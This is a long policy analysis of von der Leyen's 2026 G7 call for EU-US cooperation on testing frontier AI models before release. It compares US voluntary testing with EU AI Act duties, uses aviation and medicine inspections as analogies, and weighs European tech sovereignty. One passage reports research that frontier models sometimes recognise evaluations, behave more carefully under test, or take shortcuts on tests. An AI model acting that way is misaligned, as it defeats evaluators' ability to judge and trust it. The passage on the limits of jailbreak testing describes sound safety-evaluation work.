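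Even then, the number is a weak basis for a "common responsibility to lead". On those estimates the American share is more than twice the European one, and spending doesn't measure the ability to build AI. It does show that Europe is a very large customer, which gives the EU some leverage because American developers would not want to lose the business. But the June order had just shown that the US government could cut off those customers anyway.

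### "Risks for free, democratic societies"

Von der Leyen also wrote in the post that AI has "immense potential, but also risks for free, democratic societies", as quoted in DPA's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards* (2026). She named no particular risk, so what she had in mind can only be inferred from her other statements and the occasion.

Many Europeans would have thought first of manipulation, such as faked videos of politicians or floods of invented comments before an election. Von der Leyen's Commission had already presented a European Democracy Shield, a set of measures against disinformation and foreign interference, in November 2025. But the Trump administration wanted Europe to loosen the Digital Services Act, the EU's main legal tool against online manipulation, so if von der Leyen meant manipulation, she had a good reason not to say so in an appeal to Washington.

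She may instead have been thinking of authoritarian states that use AI against democracies. This fits the rest of the post better, because the warning leads directly to the call for Europe and the United States to work together, partly because of their shared security interests. It also fits the discussion at the lunch, where participants brought up China several times, according to POLITICO. Macron said afterwards that advanced models must not fall into the hands of authoritarian regimes. In To Manifesto's account, von der Leyen wanted "our technology" to power robots and drones, which sounds like a reference to China, the largest maker of drones, although she did not name any country.

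Alternatively, she may have meant dependence on a few powerful companies. Two weeks before the lunch, she had said that Europe must not "depend on others" for the technology behind its hospitals and power grids, as Scott reported. In May she had criticised AI business models that put profit ahead of children's safety, according to a summary by the European Commission (2026). This seems the least likely meaning of the post, because those statements were about essential services and children, not elections or free debate, and the chief executives of several of these companies were at the lunch.

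The warning may also have been about the speed of change. In February 2025, in her *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* in Paris, she said some people expected models to approach human reasoning within a year, but she was confident that AI would be safe and would "promote our values". By the lunch at Évian, she was talking about machines that do almost everything better than people. In September 2026, she called for "pacing" the development of frontier models because they could be very disruptive, according to Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). That worry does not depend on a hostile state or a greedy company. It was probably growing by June, but the wording of the post still points most clearly to authoritarian rivals.

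### Praise for Washington and silence on the June order

Payne and Brice reported that at the lunch von der Leyen praised the US government for trying to make AI companies act responsibly when they introduce powerful models. She seems to have meant Trump's executive order of 2 June, not the order to Anthropic ten days later, because To Manifesto reported that she mentioned the commerce secretary's role in leading voluntary checks on new models. The distinction was small, since the same commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had signed the letter to Anthropic.

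She did not mention that letter in her 15 June statement, and press reports do not suggest that she mentioned it on 17 June. The omission looks deliberate, since the EU avoided making a fuss about the cutoff and pushed for closer cooperation instead, according to POLITICO. Arthur Mensch of Mistral AI, who was also at the table, was asked whether the suspension had come up. He said that it "wasn't addressed head-on" and that the discussion had been about how countries depend on each other's supply chains.

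Von der Leyen's silence on the cutoff made sense. Anthropic was still negotiating with the Commerce Department, and a public complaint from Brussels could have made it harder for the US government to back down. The Commission had in any case already said that the cutoff showed why Europe should rely less on foreign AI. But avoiding the subject also meant that she made no request the US government would have had to answer. Reports of her remarks mention no request for advance notice of future cutoffs, a way to appeal them, or an exemption for hospitals and banks in allied countries.

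### What was missing, and where "alliance" came from

The proposal did not include a treaty, joint body, budget or timetable. Von der Leyen would have needed the member states' agreement to promise most of these. She did not need it to suggest a date for the Commission's AI Office to meet CAISI, its nearest American counterpart, but no such suggestion appears in the reports.

The G7 leaders did not commit to von der Leyen's proposal at the summit. They discussed access to the most advanced models but did not agree on a joint declaration about it, DPA reported. The entry for Évian in the Council of the EU's *Timeline* of international meetings on AI is about making chatbots safer for children.

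The Commission gave the idea little publicity. Its summary of her summit, published by EU Reporter as *President von der Leyen participates in G7 Summit in Evian*, quotes the 15 June statement on AI but omits the lunch and the call for the United States and Europe to work together. It mentions that she congratulated Trump on his agreement with Iran, but no conversation between them about AI. These omissions would be strange for a major diplomatic initiative, but make more sense if her staff regarded the remarks as a friendly signal to Washington at a tense moment.

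"Alliance" makes the proposal sound much firmer than it was. In the remarks the press quoted, von der Leyen spoke of "strong partners", working together and deeper cooperation, but did not use the term. It probably came naturally to headline writers because most EU members were already allied with the United States through NATO, and reporters had spent the previous five days describing the cutoff as a blow to America's allies. "Alliance" is also shorter than "closer cooperation", the phrase in Haberler's Turkish headline, which was nearer to what she had asked for.

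## How could the EU and the US test AI models together before release?

Von der Leyen explained her testing proposal by comparing AI models with aircraft. Payne and Brice reported that she said at the lunch, "We test planes before flying them," and added that the US and the EU led the world in aviation safety and could do the same in AI. Two days earlier, she had also used medical devices as an example.

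An airliner cannot carry passengers until a public authority has certified its design. Neither the US nor the EU required such approval for frontier models in June 2026, and neither does in December. The two sides therefore have no approvals to accept from each other, but they could share tests and results.

### Voluntary testing in the United States

Trump's executive order of 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a testing framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, decides with the help of classified tests. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days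 before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government together choose these partners, who get the model early so that they can secure critical infrastructure.

So the 30 days come before the release to selected partners, and the public launch may be weeks later. The order does not require the partners to be American. But when Lutnick relaxed the June order for some trusted partners on 26 June, Anthropic described those getting Mythos 5 as US organisations, according to Mayer Brown.

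No developer has to take part. The order rules out any mandatory licence or clearance for new models, a point repeated in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Some officials had earlier talked of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, but Tech Policy Press pointed out that the final text forbids that approach. In SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*, Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck called voluntary testing "the legal ceiling on executive AI review without Congress".

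Ten days later, the June order showed that the government could still use export controls to stop a model. That probably makes the voluntary framework harder to refuse. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) had already told clients of the law firm Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, that models with advanced cyber capabilities might require closer coordination with the government.

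The details of the framework are secret. In early August, several companies went to Washington to review a draft that the White House did not plan to publish (Forlini, *Fortune*, 2026). Officials finalised it that month but had not released it as of 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). At the end of September, six AI companies also signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

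CAISI runs a separate and older testing programme. It announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to match the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

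Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with few or no safeguards. Testing these versions shows how much damage a model could do if its safeguards failed, and testing the finished product shows whether the safeguards hold. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some of the testing can take place in classified settings. CAISI focuses on cybersecurity and on biological and chemical weapons.

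### Binding duties in the EU

The AI Act picks out models mainly by the amount of computing used to train them. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning a danger of large-scale harm across the EU, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as one multiplication. Engineers usually estimate the total like this:

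training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it is trained on. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training took roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, almost four times the threshold.

The amount of computing used to train a model is easy to measure but only a rough guide to its danger, since a small model trained on a large one's answers can be very capable. The Commission can therefore also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that its model poses none.

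A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It must then evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, and reduce any systemic risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but developers of models on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

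A code of practice, published in July 2025, turns these general duties into procedures. Companies can choose whether to sign it, but those that do not must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter covers four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- attacks on computer systems
- harmful manipulation of people
- loss of human control over the model

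Under the code, a developer decides in advance how much risk it will accept and tests the model against that limit. It normally also has to bring in independent evaluators. It must report the results to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market, but if it needs longer, it can send an interim version and finish the report within 15 working days. All five companies with CAISI agreements signed the code's safety chapter in 2025, so the EU and the US would be dealing with the same developers.

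Chris Canal, head of the evaluation company EquiStamp, worked with the EU on its approach. In Axios' *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom* (2026), he explained that researchers start with a specific threat, such as biological weapons, and collect historical data on it. They then measure how much more a criminal could do with the model's help. A model's high score on a biology exam would not be enough to show that it is dangerous, because the same information might already be in a library.

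The AI Office can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and ask for access to the source code. The Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, so when von der Leyen described the law at Évian, she could not yet enforce it against the executives present. In November 2025, the Commission had proposed amendments, known as the digital omnibus, mainly to delay the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. The amendments left the main duties for frontier models in place.

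### The two systems compared

| Question | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Is testing compulsory? | No | Yes, by the developer |
| Which models? | Those above a classified threshold for hacking ability, and others by agreement with CAISI | Those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and others the Commission designates |
| When? | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners; CAISI also tests after release | The developer tests before and after release; the AI Office can step in, mainly after release |
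| Who tests? | NSA, CAISI and other agencies | The developer, independent evaluators and, if necessary, the AI Office |
| Who sees the results? | The government and the developer | The developer and the AI Office, with a public summary in some cases |
| Who can stop a release? | The developer; the government only under other laws, such as export controls | The developer; the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
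| What is the penalty? | None for staying out | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |

American officials often see a model earlier than their European counterparts do, even though the EU has the stricter law. CAISI may have worked on a model for weeks before launch, while the AI Office may not see the developer's report until launch day. Von der Leyen wanted evaluators to cooperate before release, and the voluntary American system is closer to that than the EU's own.

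The two thresholds also cover different models. A huge model that is poor at hacking could fall under the European rules but not the American framework, while a small model built for hacking could fall under only the American framework. European officials cannot work out how many models meet both thresholds, because the American one is classified.

### How the two sides accept each other's aircraft

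The EU and the US signed an agreement on civil aviation safety in 2008, and it took effect in 2011. It builds on decades of similar agreements between the US and individual European countries.

When Boeing designs an airliner, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checks the design against American rules and certifies it. Boeing then applies to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which concentrates its review on points where European rules differ, unusual features and parts that have caused trouble before, and then issues its own certificate. For many small changes and simple parts, EASA accepts the American approval without a technical review. Airbus goes through the same process in the other direction. A joint board settles disagreements, and each authority can still act if it thinks an aircraft is unsafe.

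Europe used that right in March 2019, after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX had killed 346 people. EASA grounded the aircraft a day before the FAA did. Investigators later found that the FAA had left much of the certification work to Boeing employees. EASA then reviewed the redesigned flight controls itself and let the aircraft return in January 2021, two months after the FAA. The agreement stayed in force, but EASA has since looked more closely at American designs.

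Medicine inspections are a more modest model, and probably a better one for AI. Since 2019, the EU and the US have relied on each other's inspections of factories that make medicines for people. If American inspectors have checked a plant in Ohio, European inspectors do not normally have to go there. Each side still decides for itself whether to approve the medicine. AI evaluators could likewise accept each other's tests while still making their own decisions.

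### What an agreement on AI would need

The evaluators would first have to agree on the test questions, the testing conditions and which results count as dangerous. The conditions matter because a model's score depends partly on how many attempts it gets, which tools it can use and how skilled the testers are. For example, one laboratory might let a model try to break into a computer system once, while another might let it try a hundred times. Cybersecurity looks like the easiest place to start, since both the EU and US systems cover it.

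European evaluators would also need access to unreleased models, including versions without safeguards. They could work in the developer's offices or through a secure connection, so that the model's weights never left the company. The American and British AI safety institutes set a precedent in late 2024, when they jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, with both companies' voluntary agreement. Nothing in the executive order prevents a developer from inviting European officials too, although under export controls like those in the June order the developer would need a licence first.

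Protecting secrets would be harder. A report that explains exactly how a model broke into a power station's computers would also show attackers how to do it. The AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information, including business secrets, with foreign regulators once the two sides have a confidentiality arrangement. The EU and the US have had a security agreement for classified material since 2007, but it only covers how each side protects what it receives, so the NSA would still have to be willing to share its tests. A workable compromise might be for the NSA to keep its classified tests to itself while CAISI, which leads the unclassified evaluations, cooperates with the AI Office.

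The last step would be mutual recognition, with the AI Office accepting CAISI tests as evidence under the AI Act and CAISI accepting European results. The Act already lets testing bodies from countries that have an agreement with the EU check high-risk AI systems, but this does not cover frontier models. The AI Office could probably start without a treaty by treating a good CAISI report as independent evidence when it reviews a developer's own evidence.

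Recognition also depends on trust, and CAISI had a difficult autumn. According to the Associated Press report in ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and had no permanent leader in early November. It had also stopped publishing its research. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials there because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Some critics feared that political pressure would soften CAISI's findings, while others thought CAISI might gain influence and money.

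CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. On 29 September, Trump had ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence*. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says the centre's tasks include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The AI Office's most natural partner in Washington therefore also has the job of resisting laws like the AI Act.

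### One model in both systems

Suppose a Californian company is training a model called Heron and wants to release it in Europe and the United States on 1 March 2027. The American steps below follow the text of the executive order because the framework itself is secret.

In October 2026 the company calculates that the training will take 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. It has two weeks to notify the Commission, but it does not have to notify the US government.

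Training ends in December. The company asks the US government whether Heron is a covered frontier model, and the NSA decides that it is. From 4 January, government testers have 30 days to test Heron. CAISI tests a version without safeguards and finds that it can break into the control systems of a water plant. CAISI also finds a jailbreak that gets the finished version to do the same.

The company can fix the problem, delay the launch or go ahead. If it goes ahead, the government can pressure it or send an export-control letter like the one Anthropic received. Suppose the company fixes the jailbreak and gives Heron to a few trusted partners in February.

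For Europe, the company runs its own tests over the same weeks and hires an independent evaluator, who might not find the same jailbreak. The AI Office receives the company's report on 1 March, the day Heron goes on sale. A careful company would include CAISI's finding, but the AI Office has no direct way to check with CAISI. If it has doubts, it can ask for documents, test Heron itself and eventually have the Commission restrict or withdraw the model, but by then millions of people may be using it.

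Under a joint arrangement, European evaluators would work alongside CAISI in January. Both sides would see the jailbreak at the same time and check the repair before the launch. The company would prepare one set of tests instead of two. Washington and Brussels could still disagree about the release, but they would have the same evidence. A cutoff would also be less likely to surprise European users.

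### Where the comparison with aircraft fails

Aviation aims to keep failures that would destroy an airliner below about one in a billion flight hours. Nobody can fly a prototype for that long, so engineers estimate the risk from the failure rates of its parts. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours.

This method doesn't work for AI models, which have no separate parts with known failure rates. Evaluators have to try to make the model fail, and that can prove little. If testers attack a model for *n* hours without success, they can be 95% confident only that the true success rate is below about 3/*n* per hour. After the 1,000 hours in which outsiders found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, the limit was 0.003 per hour, so 10,000 people attacking for an hour each could still find up to 30. Even this assumes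 that later attackers are no better than the testers, and attackers, unlike metal fatigue in a wing, deliberately look for the weakest point.

Unlike an aircraft wing, an AI model can also behave differently during a test. Researchers have found that frontier models sometimes recognise an evaluation and act more carefully, and that they sometimes find shortcuts to the right answer without showing the skill the test was meant to measure.

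There is also little agreement on what makes a good test, and the EU and the US do not agree on who should write the standards. Aviation rules grew out of a century of accidents, most of which investigators could explain. AI has a much shorter history and fewer public records. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith" alone. If a joint programme kept its tests and results secret, Europeans would have to rely on much the same faith.

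Testers would also have less time than aviation authorities do. Certifying a new airliner takes years, and the design then stays largely the same for decades, with the authorities checking significant changes. An AI developer can change a model's safeguards overnight, connect it to new tools or replace it within months. If it publishes the weights, anyone can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies. Any agreement would need rules on which changes require a new test, because a certificate might otherwise be out of date within months.

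Finally, the aviation agreement works partly because the US needs Europe to accept Boeing's designs and Europe needs the US to accept Airbus's. Almost all the frontier models in a transatlantic testing programme would be American, so the US would gain little from having European models tested for it. Europe would have to offer something else, such as skilled evaluators or less duplicate testing for American companies that sell there. Reducing duplicate testing is probably the stronger offer, because those companies have to comply with the AI Act anyway.

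## How did she reconcile the proposal with European technological sovereignty?

Von der Leyen treated technological sovereignty as having European technology to fall back on while still using American technology. On that view, Europe could ask the United States for access to the best AI models while paying to develop its own. The position is consistent, but it depended on the United States keeping access open and Europe developing its own models quickly enough, neither of which she could promise.

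### Two statements, twelve days apart

On 3 June 2026, von der Leyen said Europe "cannot afford to depend on others" for the technologies that keep its hospitals, energy grids and other services running (European Commission, *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience*, 2026). In Évian on 15 June, she said Europe wanted "our own AI future, not in isolation" but with trusted partners, and called the point about isolation "very important".

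Taken literally, the two statements conflict, because a European bank that uses an American model depends on others. The European Commission's definition of sovereignty removes most of the conflict. *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026) defines it as the ability to "develop, control and scale" critical technologies while reducing strategic dependencies. The Commission rules out "isolation, protectionism, or tech decoupling" and counts cooperation with trusted partners among the ways to become sovereign. Europe could therefore keep buying American AI as long as it could cope if the supply stopped.

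The June order came between the two statements, and the Commission used it to argue for both independence and cooperation. On 14 June its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told Euronews (2026) that such emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners". The next day Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" and asked for cooperation on powerful models. She also said the episode underlined the need for technological sovereignty, according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). Von der Leyen left these comments to her colleagues, which made it easier for her to praise Washington at the lunch two days later.

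In the 15 June statement she took the same approach to other dependencies. Her policy on trade with China was "de-risk, not decouple", meaning that Europe should produce more at home and sign trade agreements with more countries. For energy, she wanted export routes that avoid the Strait of Hormuz. These remedies require other sellers or routes. But frontier models came from the United States and China, and few people in Brussels would have called China a trusted partner on AI, so Europe had no alternative to American suppliers until it had comparable models of its own.

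### What had changed since Paris

In her speech at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, von der Leyen mentioned the United States only as a competitor. She disagreed with people who said it had already pulled ahead, and said global leadership was "still up for grabs". She did not use the word "sovereignty", propose cooperation with Washington or ask for access to American models. She argued that Europe should stop chasing its rivals' strengths and invest in its own, namely using AI in industry, cooperating across borders and developing open source software.

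She had already set out much of the practical programme. She wanted AI gigafactories where researchers and companies could train very large models together, and compared them with CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. She also announced InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion, of which companies and investors had pledged €150 billion and the EU would add €50 billion. She emphasised industrial use, as she later did in Évian.

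By June 2026 she was describing dependence as a danger and the United States as a partner. Both changes probably happened because American models had advanced so far. In early 2025 being behind mainly meant losing business, but by the time of Mythos it also meant that European banks lacked a tool that could protect them.

Her ambitions for European models also grew. After a meeting of EU leaders in Dublin on 13 November, she said Europe needed €500 billion for, among other things, more computing power and top models of its own, according to trend.at's *EU braucht 500 Milliarden Euro für KI-Wettbewerb* (2026).

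### How much Europe depends on American technology

The EU relies on foreign suppliers for more than 80% of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property, according to the broadest figure the Commission uses. The figure comes from a 2024 report on competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank. It covers all foreign suppliers, so it overstates reliance on the United States.

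Three American companies control over 70% of the European market for cloud computing, in which customers rent computing power and software over the internet. European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed there, according to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). Many businesses also access frontier AI models through the same three companies.

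The EU produces about 10% of the world's chips. *EU Tech Sovereignty Package* (Blancato, 2026), a brief for Harvard's Belfer Center, notes that this share has been stable at 8–10% since the 1990s. Europe is much weaker in AI chips, though CEPA, a think tank in Washington, slightly exaggerated when it wrote that Americans alone produce them. American companies such as Nvidia design most of the leading ones, but TSMC in Taiwan makes them using machines from ASML in the Netherlands, which gives Europe some bargaining power over chips that it lacks over frontier models.

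The National reported in August that 70–80% of Europeans use American AI models, but it gave no source. The figure can hardly apply to the whole population, since the EU's statistics office found that only about a third of people aged 16 to 74 had used generative AI in 2025. It is more believable as a share of Europeans who use AI.

### The Tech Sovereignty package

The Commission's answer to these figures was the Tech Sovereignty package of 3 June, which consists of two proposed laws and two strategies.

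| Part | Main measures | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| Chips Act 2.0 | Support for a European factory for advanced AI chips, faster permits, help in finding customers | Proposed law that needs the approval of Parliament and the Council |
| Cloud and AI Development Act | Faster permits for data centres, sovereignty levels for public-sector cloud services, research on frontier AI | Proposed law, still under discussion in November 2026 |
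| Open Source Strategy | About €2 billion over seven years from public and private sources, wider use in public offices | Policy paper, not binding |
| Roadmap on digitalisation and AI in energy | Connecting data centres to the grid, AI tools for energy companies | Policy paper, with separate rules for rating data centres |

The first Chips Act, from 2022, subsidised factories but disappointed because Europe had too few buyers for advanced chips, according to Blancato. The new proposal is therefore meant to connect chipmakers with customers such as carmakers and data centres. The Commission estimates that Europe's chip industry needs another €120 billion. Blancato expects only a modest rise in production and thinks Europe is more likely to get better at designing specialised AI chips.

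The Cloud and AI Development Act is the part that would affect American companies most directly. It would sort cloud services for public bodies into four levels of sovereignty, and each government would decide which level a particular use requires. The large American providers would qualify for level 1 and could reach level 2 through joint ventures majority-owned by a European company. Level 3 would exclude them unless the Commission made an exception, and level 4 would require full EU control. According to Blancato, only about 1% of public-sector data, mainly in defence, national security and critical infrastructure, would fall under level 4.

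The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would put "not in isolation" into law by keeping the European market open to companies from partner countries that meet the required level. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) reports that several European groups support the plan, while others, mostly from outside the EU, find it discriminatory. Irion and Warso (2026) object in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* that the law is more likely to "preserve the status quo". Their objection seems better founded than the complaint about discrimination, because governments could keep their American suppliers by choosing low levels.

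The law is also some way from taking effect, because members of the European Parliament were still working on the text in November. Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that they wanted it to increase European control over essential technology and help European companies grow.

The law would not have kept Fable 5 running even if it had been in force on 12 June. A ministry could have stored its files on a fully European cloud and still lost access to the model when Anthropic had to switch it off. The sovereignty levels can reduce dependence where European suppliers exist, as they do for data storage, but no European company has built a frontier model.

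### AI gigafactories

The gigafactories are meant to help fill that gap. In July the Commission invited companies to bid for seven of them, offering €10 billion in public money and hoping to attract another €20 billion from private investors (McNeil, 2026, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*). In Dublin in November, von der Leyen still described the plan as seven sites and about €30 billion (Xinhua, 2026, *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team*).

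McNeil reports that each site should have at least 100,000 advanced AI chips, although the Commission asked in its June paper for computing power equal to 75,000 chips. Together, the sites would more than double the capacity of the EU's 19 existing public AI centres.

The gigafactory budget is still small by American standards. Five American companies were expected to invest $450 billion in AI in 2026, according to The National. At that rate, they would spend that much in about four weeks. The comparison is a little unfair because those companies serve customers worldwide, but a European developer would have to compete with models trained at that scale.

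The €500 billion that von der Leyen mentioned in Dublin would be a more substantial sum. She said it should come from private investors and the next long-term EU budget, which starts in 2028, and promised a proposal on how to finance technological sovereignty. NewsIreland.EU's *EU launches €500bn AI push as Dublin defends US tech* (2026) reported that on 30 November the Commission received a "blueprint" for closing the gap with the United States and China. As the headline indicates, not every member state wanted to push aside American companies, many of which have their European headquarters in Ireland.

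The gigafactories will probably also run mostly on American-designed chips, at least at first. If Washington stopped selling these chips, the ones already installed would keep working, so an embargo would hurt Europe over several years, whereas the June order cut off access to a model in one evening. Computing centres in Europe are therefore worth having even if their hardware is foreign.

### Securing access while Europe builds

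Von der Leyen's case for pursuing both aims has to be pieced together from several statements:

1. Europe needs the best models now, to protect its banks and public services and to keep its industry competitive.
2. Building its own will take years.
3. Europe should therefore secure access to American models while it builds.

A power company in Spain, for instance, could use an American model to find flaws in its control systems in 2026 and switch to a European one once it is good enough. The Commission hopes to triple Europe's data centre capacity in five to seven years and meet all of Europe's needs by 2035, but power grid operators can't wait that long to check their systems for known types of flaws.

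The first two steps of her argument are hard to dispute. But the conclusion also assumes that Europe will keep its access to American models for as long as it needs to build its own capacity, and that relying on those models in the meantime will not stop European ones from emerging. Her critics disputed both assumptions.

### Access can be withdrawn

Sébastien Lecornu, the French prime minister, attacked the assumption about access in the week of the summit. "We cannot rely on the goodwill of certain partners," he said, citing the Anthropic cutoff, ICTbusiness reported. French politicians who agree on little else reacted similarly. The conservative Bruno Retailleau warned that a country dependent on others for technology could be unplugged overnight, and the left-winger Jean-Luc Mélenchon spoke of "a digital colony of the U.S.", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.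 In August the foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, told French employers that whoever controls the models could restrict access "to coerce or punish us".

The risk is real, but it doesn't mean Europe should refuse American models while it can get them. Much depends on what still works after access ends. If the Spanish power company has used a model to find and repair 200 flaws, the repairs remain after a cutoff. But a hospital that has built its appointment system around the same model, with no substitute, would have to turn patients away the next morning.

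There is therefore a good case for using American models for security work and other jobs with lasting results. The case is weaker for services that need the model every day, unless their operators keep a substitute ready. In June, many of Anthropic's customers could use the company's older models, which the order didn't cover, but a broader order could have cut off access to those too.

### The time to build is short

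Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral AI, has warned that Europe has little time to build an independent base. His company would benefit from any rush to buy European, but the official timetable partly supports his warning. The Commission invited bids for the gigafactories only in July 2026, seventeen months after von der Leyen announced the idea in Paris, and the budget that is supposed to pay for much of the larger plan does not begin until 2028.

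Other obstacles are physical. The Decoder points to a lack of large data centres and power generation, and a Commission report cited by McNeil found that electricity in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States and China. Europe also has few AI companies on which to base a strategy. Stanciuc (2026), in *Europe frets over American AI as the tech world descends on France*, reports that critics elsewhere in the EU considered Mistral alone a weak basis for a continental strategy.

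The argument for access holds even if Mensch's warning is right, because the later Europe is, the longer it will need American models. But an arrangement that has to last until 2035 is hardly temporary, and informal goodwill is a poor basis for it. Von der Leyen would have needed firm terms from Washington, which she apparently did not ask for at Évian.

### American models may crowd out European ones

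Every subscription to an American model helps fund the developer's next one. It also gives staff a reason to learn that company's tools, and after a few years switching can mean rewriting software and retraining people. A European developer might then produce a good model but find that its likely customers don't want to switch.

The Commission shares this worry. In its June report to Parliament, it predicted that businesses and public authorities would keep relying on American AI "to the detriment of European service providers", as quoted by McNeil. The European cloud computing market grew strongly after 2017, yet European providers' share of it roughly halved. Winning "the battle of adoption", as von der Leyen wants to do, could have the same result in AI, with Europeans using much more of it and American companies collecting most of the revenue.

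Adopting American AI could also help European suppliers, because companies that learn to use AI become better customers for every supplier. A factory that has organized its production data for an American model can use the same data with a European one. The EU's Data Act also has rules to make it easier to switch between cloud providers, but the Commission admits in its cloud proposal that those rules do nothing by themselves to create stronger European competitors. Creating them probably requires public bodies to buy European AI while it is still somewhat worse than the American alternative.

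### The price of doing without

Refusing American technology altogether would cost far more than the €500 billion that von der Leyen asked for in Dublin. CEPA cites several recent estimates that replacing foreign technology, software and services would cost Europe between €3 trillion and €5 trillion, with no guarantee of success.

Isolation would also slow growth, because European companies would have to compete with American ones while using weaker tools. It would make Europe less safe in the short run too, because a criminal group that gets hold of a frontier model could attack before its targets have a European equivalent.

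These are good arguments against isolation, but hardly anyone was proposing it. Lecornu's objection to relying on American goodwill is compatible with buying American products. The debate was over how much to spend on European alternatives and how far to favour them in public contracts.

### Whether Europe can do both

Zach Meyers, research director at CERRE, a think tank in Brussels, told the Associated Press that the cutoff showed how countries "can be put in an extremely vulnerable position". He described a general anxiety in Europe and "a desire to do something about it, whatever that is". But the Commission has defined sovereignty so broadly that it is hard to say when Europe would have enough of it. A European model almost as good as the best American ones might be sufficient for a hospital but inadequate for an intelligence service.

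Bitter, writing for the G7 Research Group, concluded that the G7 members did not accept that they had to choose between sovereignty and cooperation and intended to pursue both. He wrote that it "remains to be seen" whether they could keep doing so in the long term.

Europe can consistently buy American AI while developing its own, and a credible alternative would even improve its bargaining position with Washington. The two goals conflict when the EU writes rules for public spending. France wanted the Cloud and AI Development Act to prefer European suppliers, while Germany wanted a more open approach. The Commission left out an explicit "Buy European" rule to avoid American retaliation, according to Blancato. The wish to stay on good terms with the United States had therefore already weakened von der Leyen's plan to reduce Europe's dependence on it, two weeks before she asked for a closer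 partnership.

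## How did the US government respond?

Press coverage of the summit records no direct American answer to von der Leyen. Trump and his officials talked about AI in general and about the dispute over Anthropic's models. They settled most of that dispute within two weeks by dealing with Anthropic rather than Europe. Access to Fable 5 resumed worldwide on 1 July, while access to Mythos 5 at first resumed only for American organisations.

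### What Trump and the White House said

After the lunch, Trump told a press conference that the meeting on AI had been "excellent". Axios reported that he said AI was "both great and could be bad" and that the United States was leading China. Sitting beside Modi that day, he called the meeting "very productive" and then talked about how many AI plants America was building, according to a transcript, *G7 Press Conference* (2026). He did not mention a partnership with Europe in any of these remarks.

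Reporters also asked about Anthropic, and Trump said negotiations with the company were "going fine" (Holland, 2026). He was meeting Dario Amodei in public for the first time since the June order.

The closest thing to an answer on testing came second-hand, from Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs. He told reporters that the governments and companies had discussed a US-led forum in which democracies could agree on AI safety standards. Helping to write the standards would be a "pathway" to continued access to frontier models. Von der Leyen had described two partners with similar goals, but in Lehane's version the United States leads and other countries gain access by joining. Lehane's account is weak evidence of what the administration had decided, because his company would benefit from a single American-led standard.

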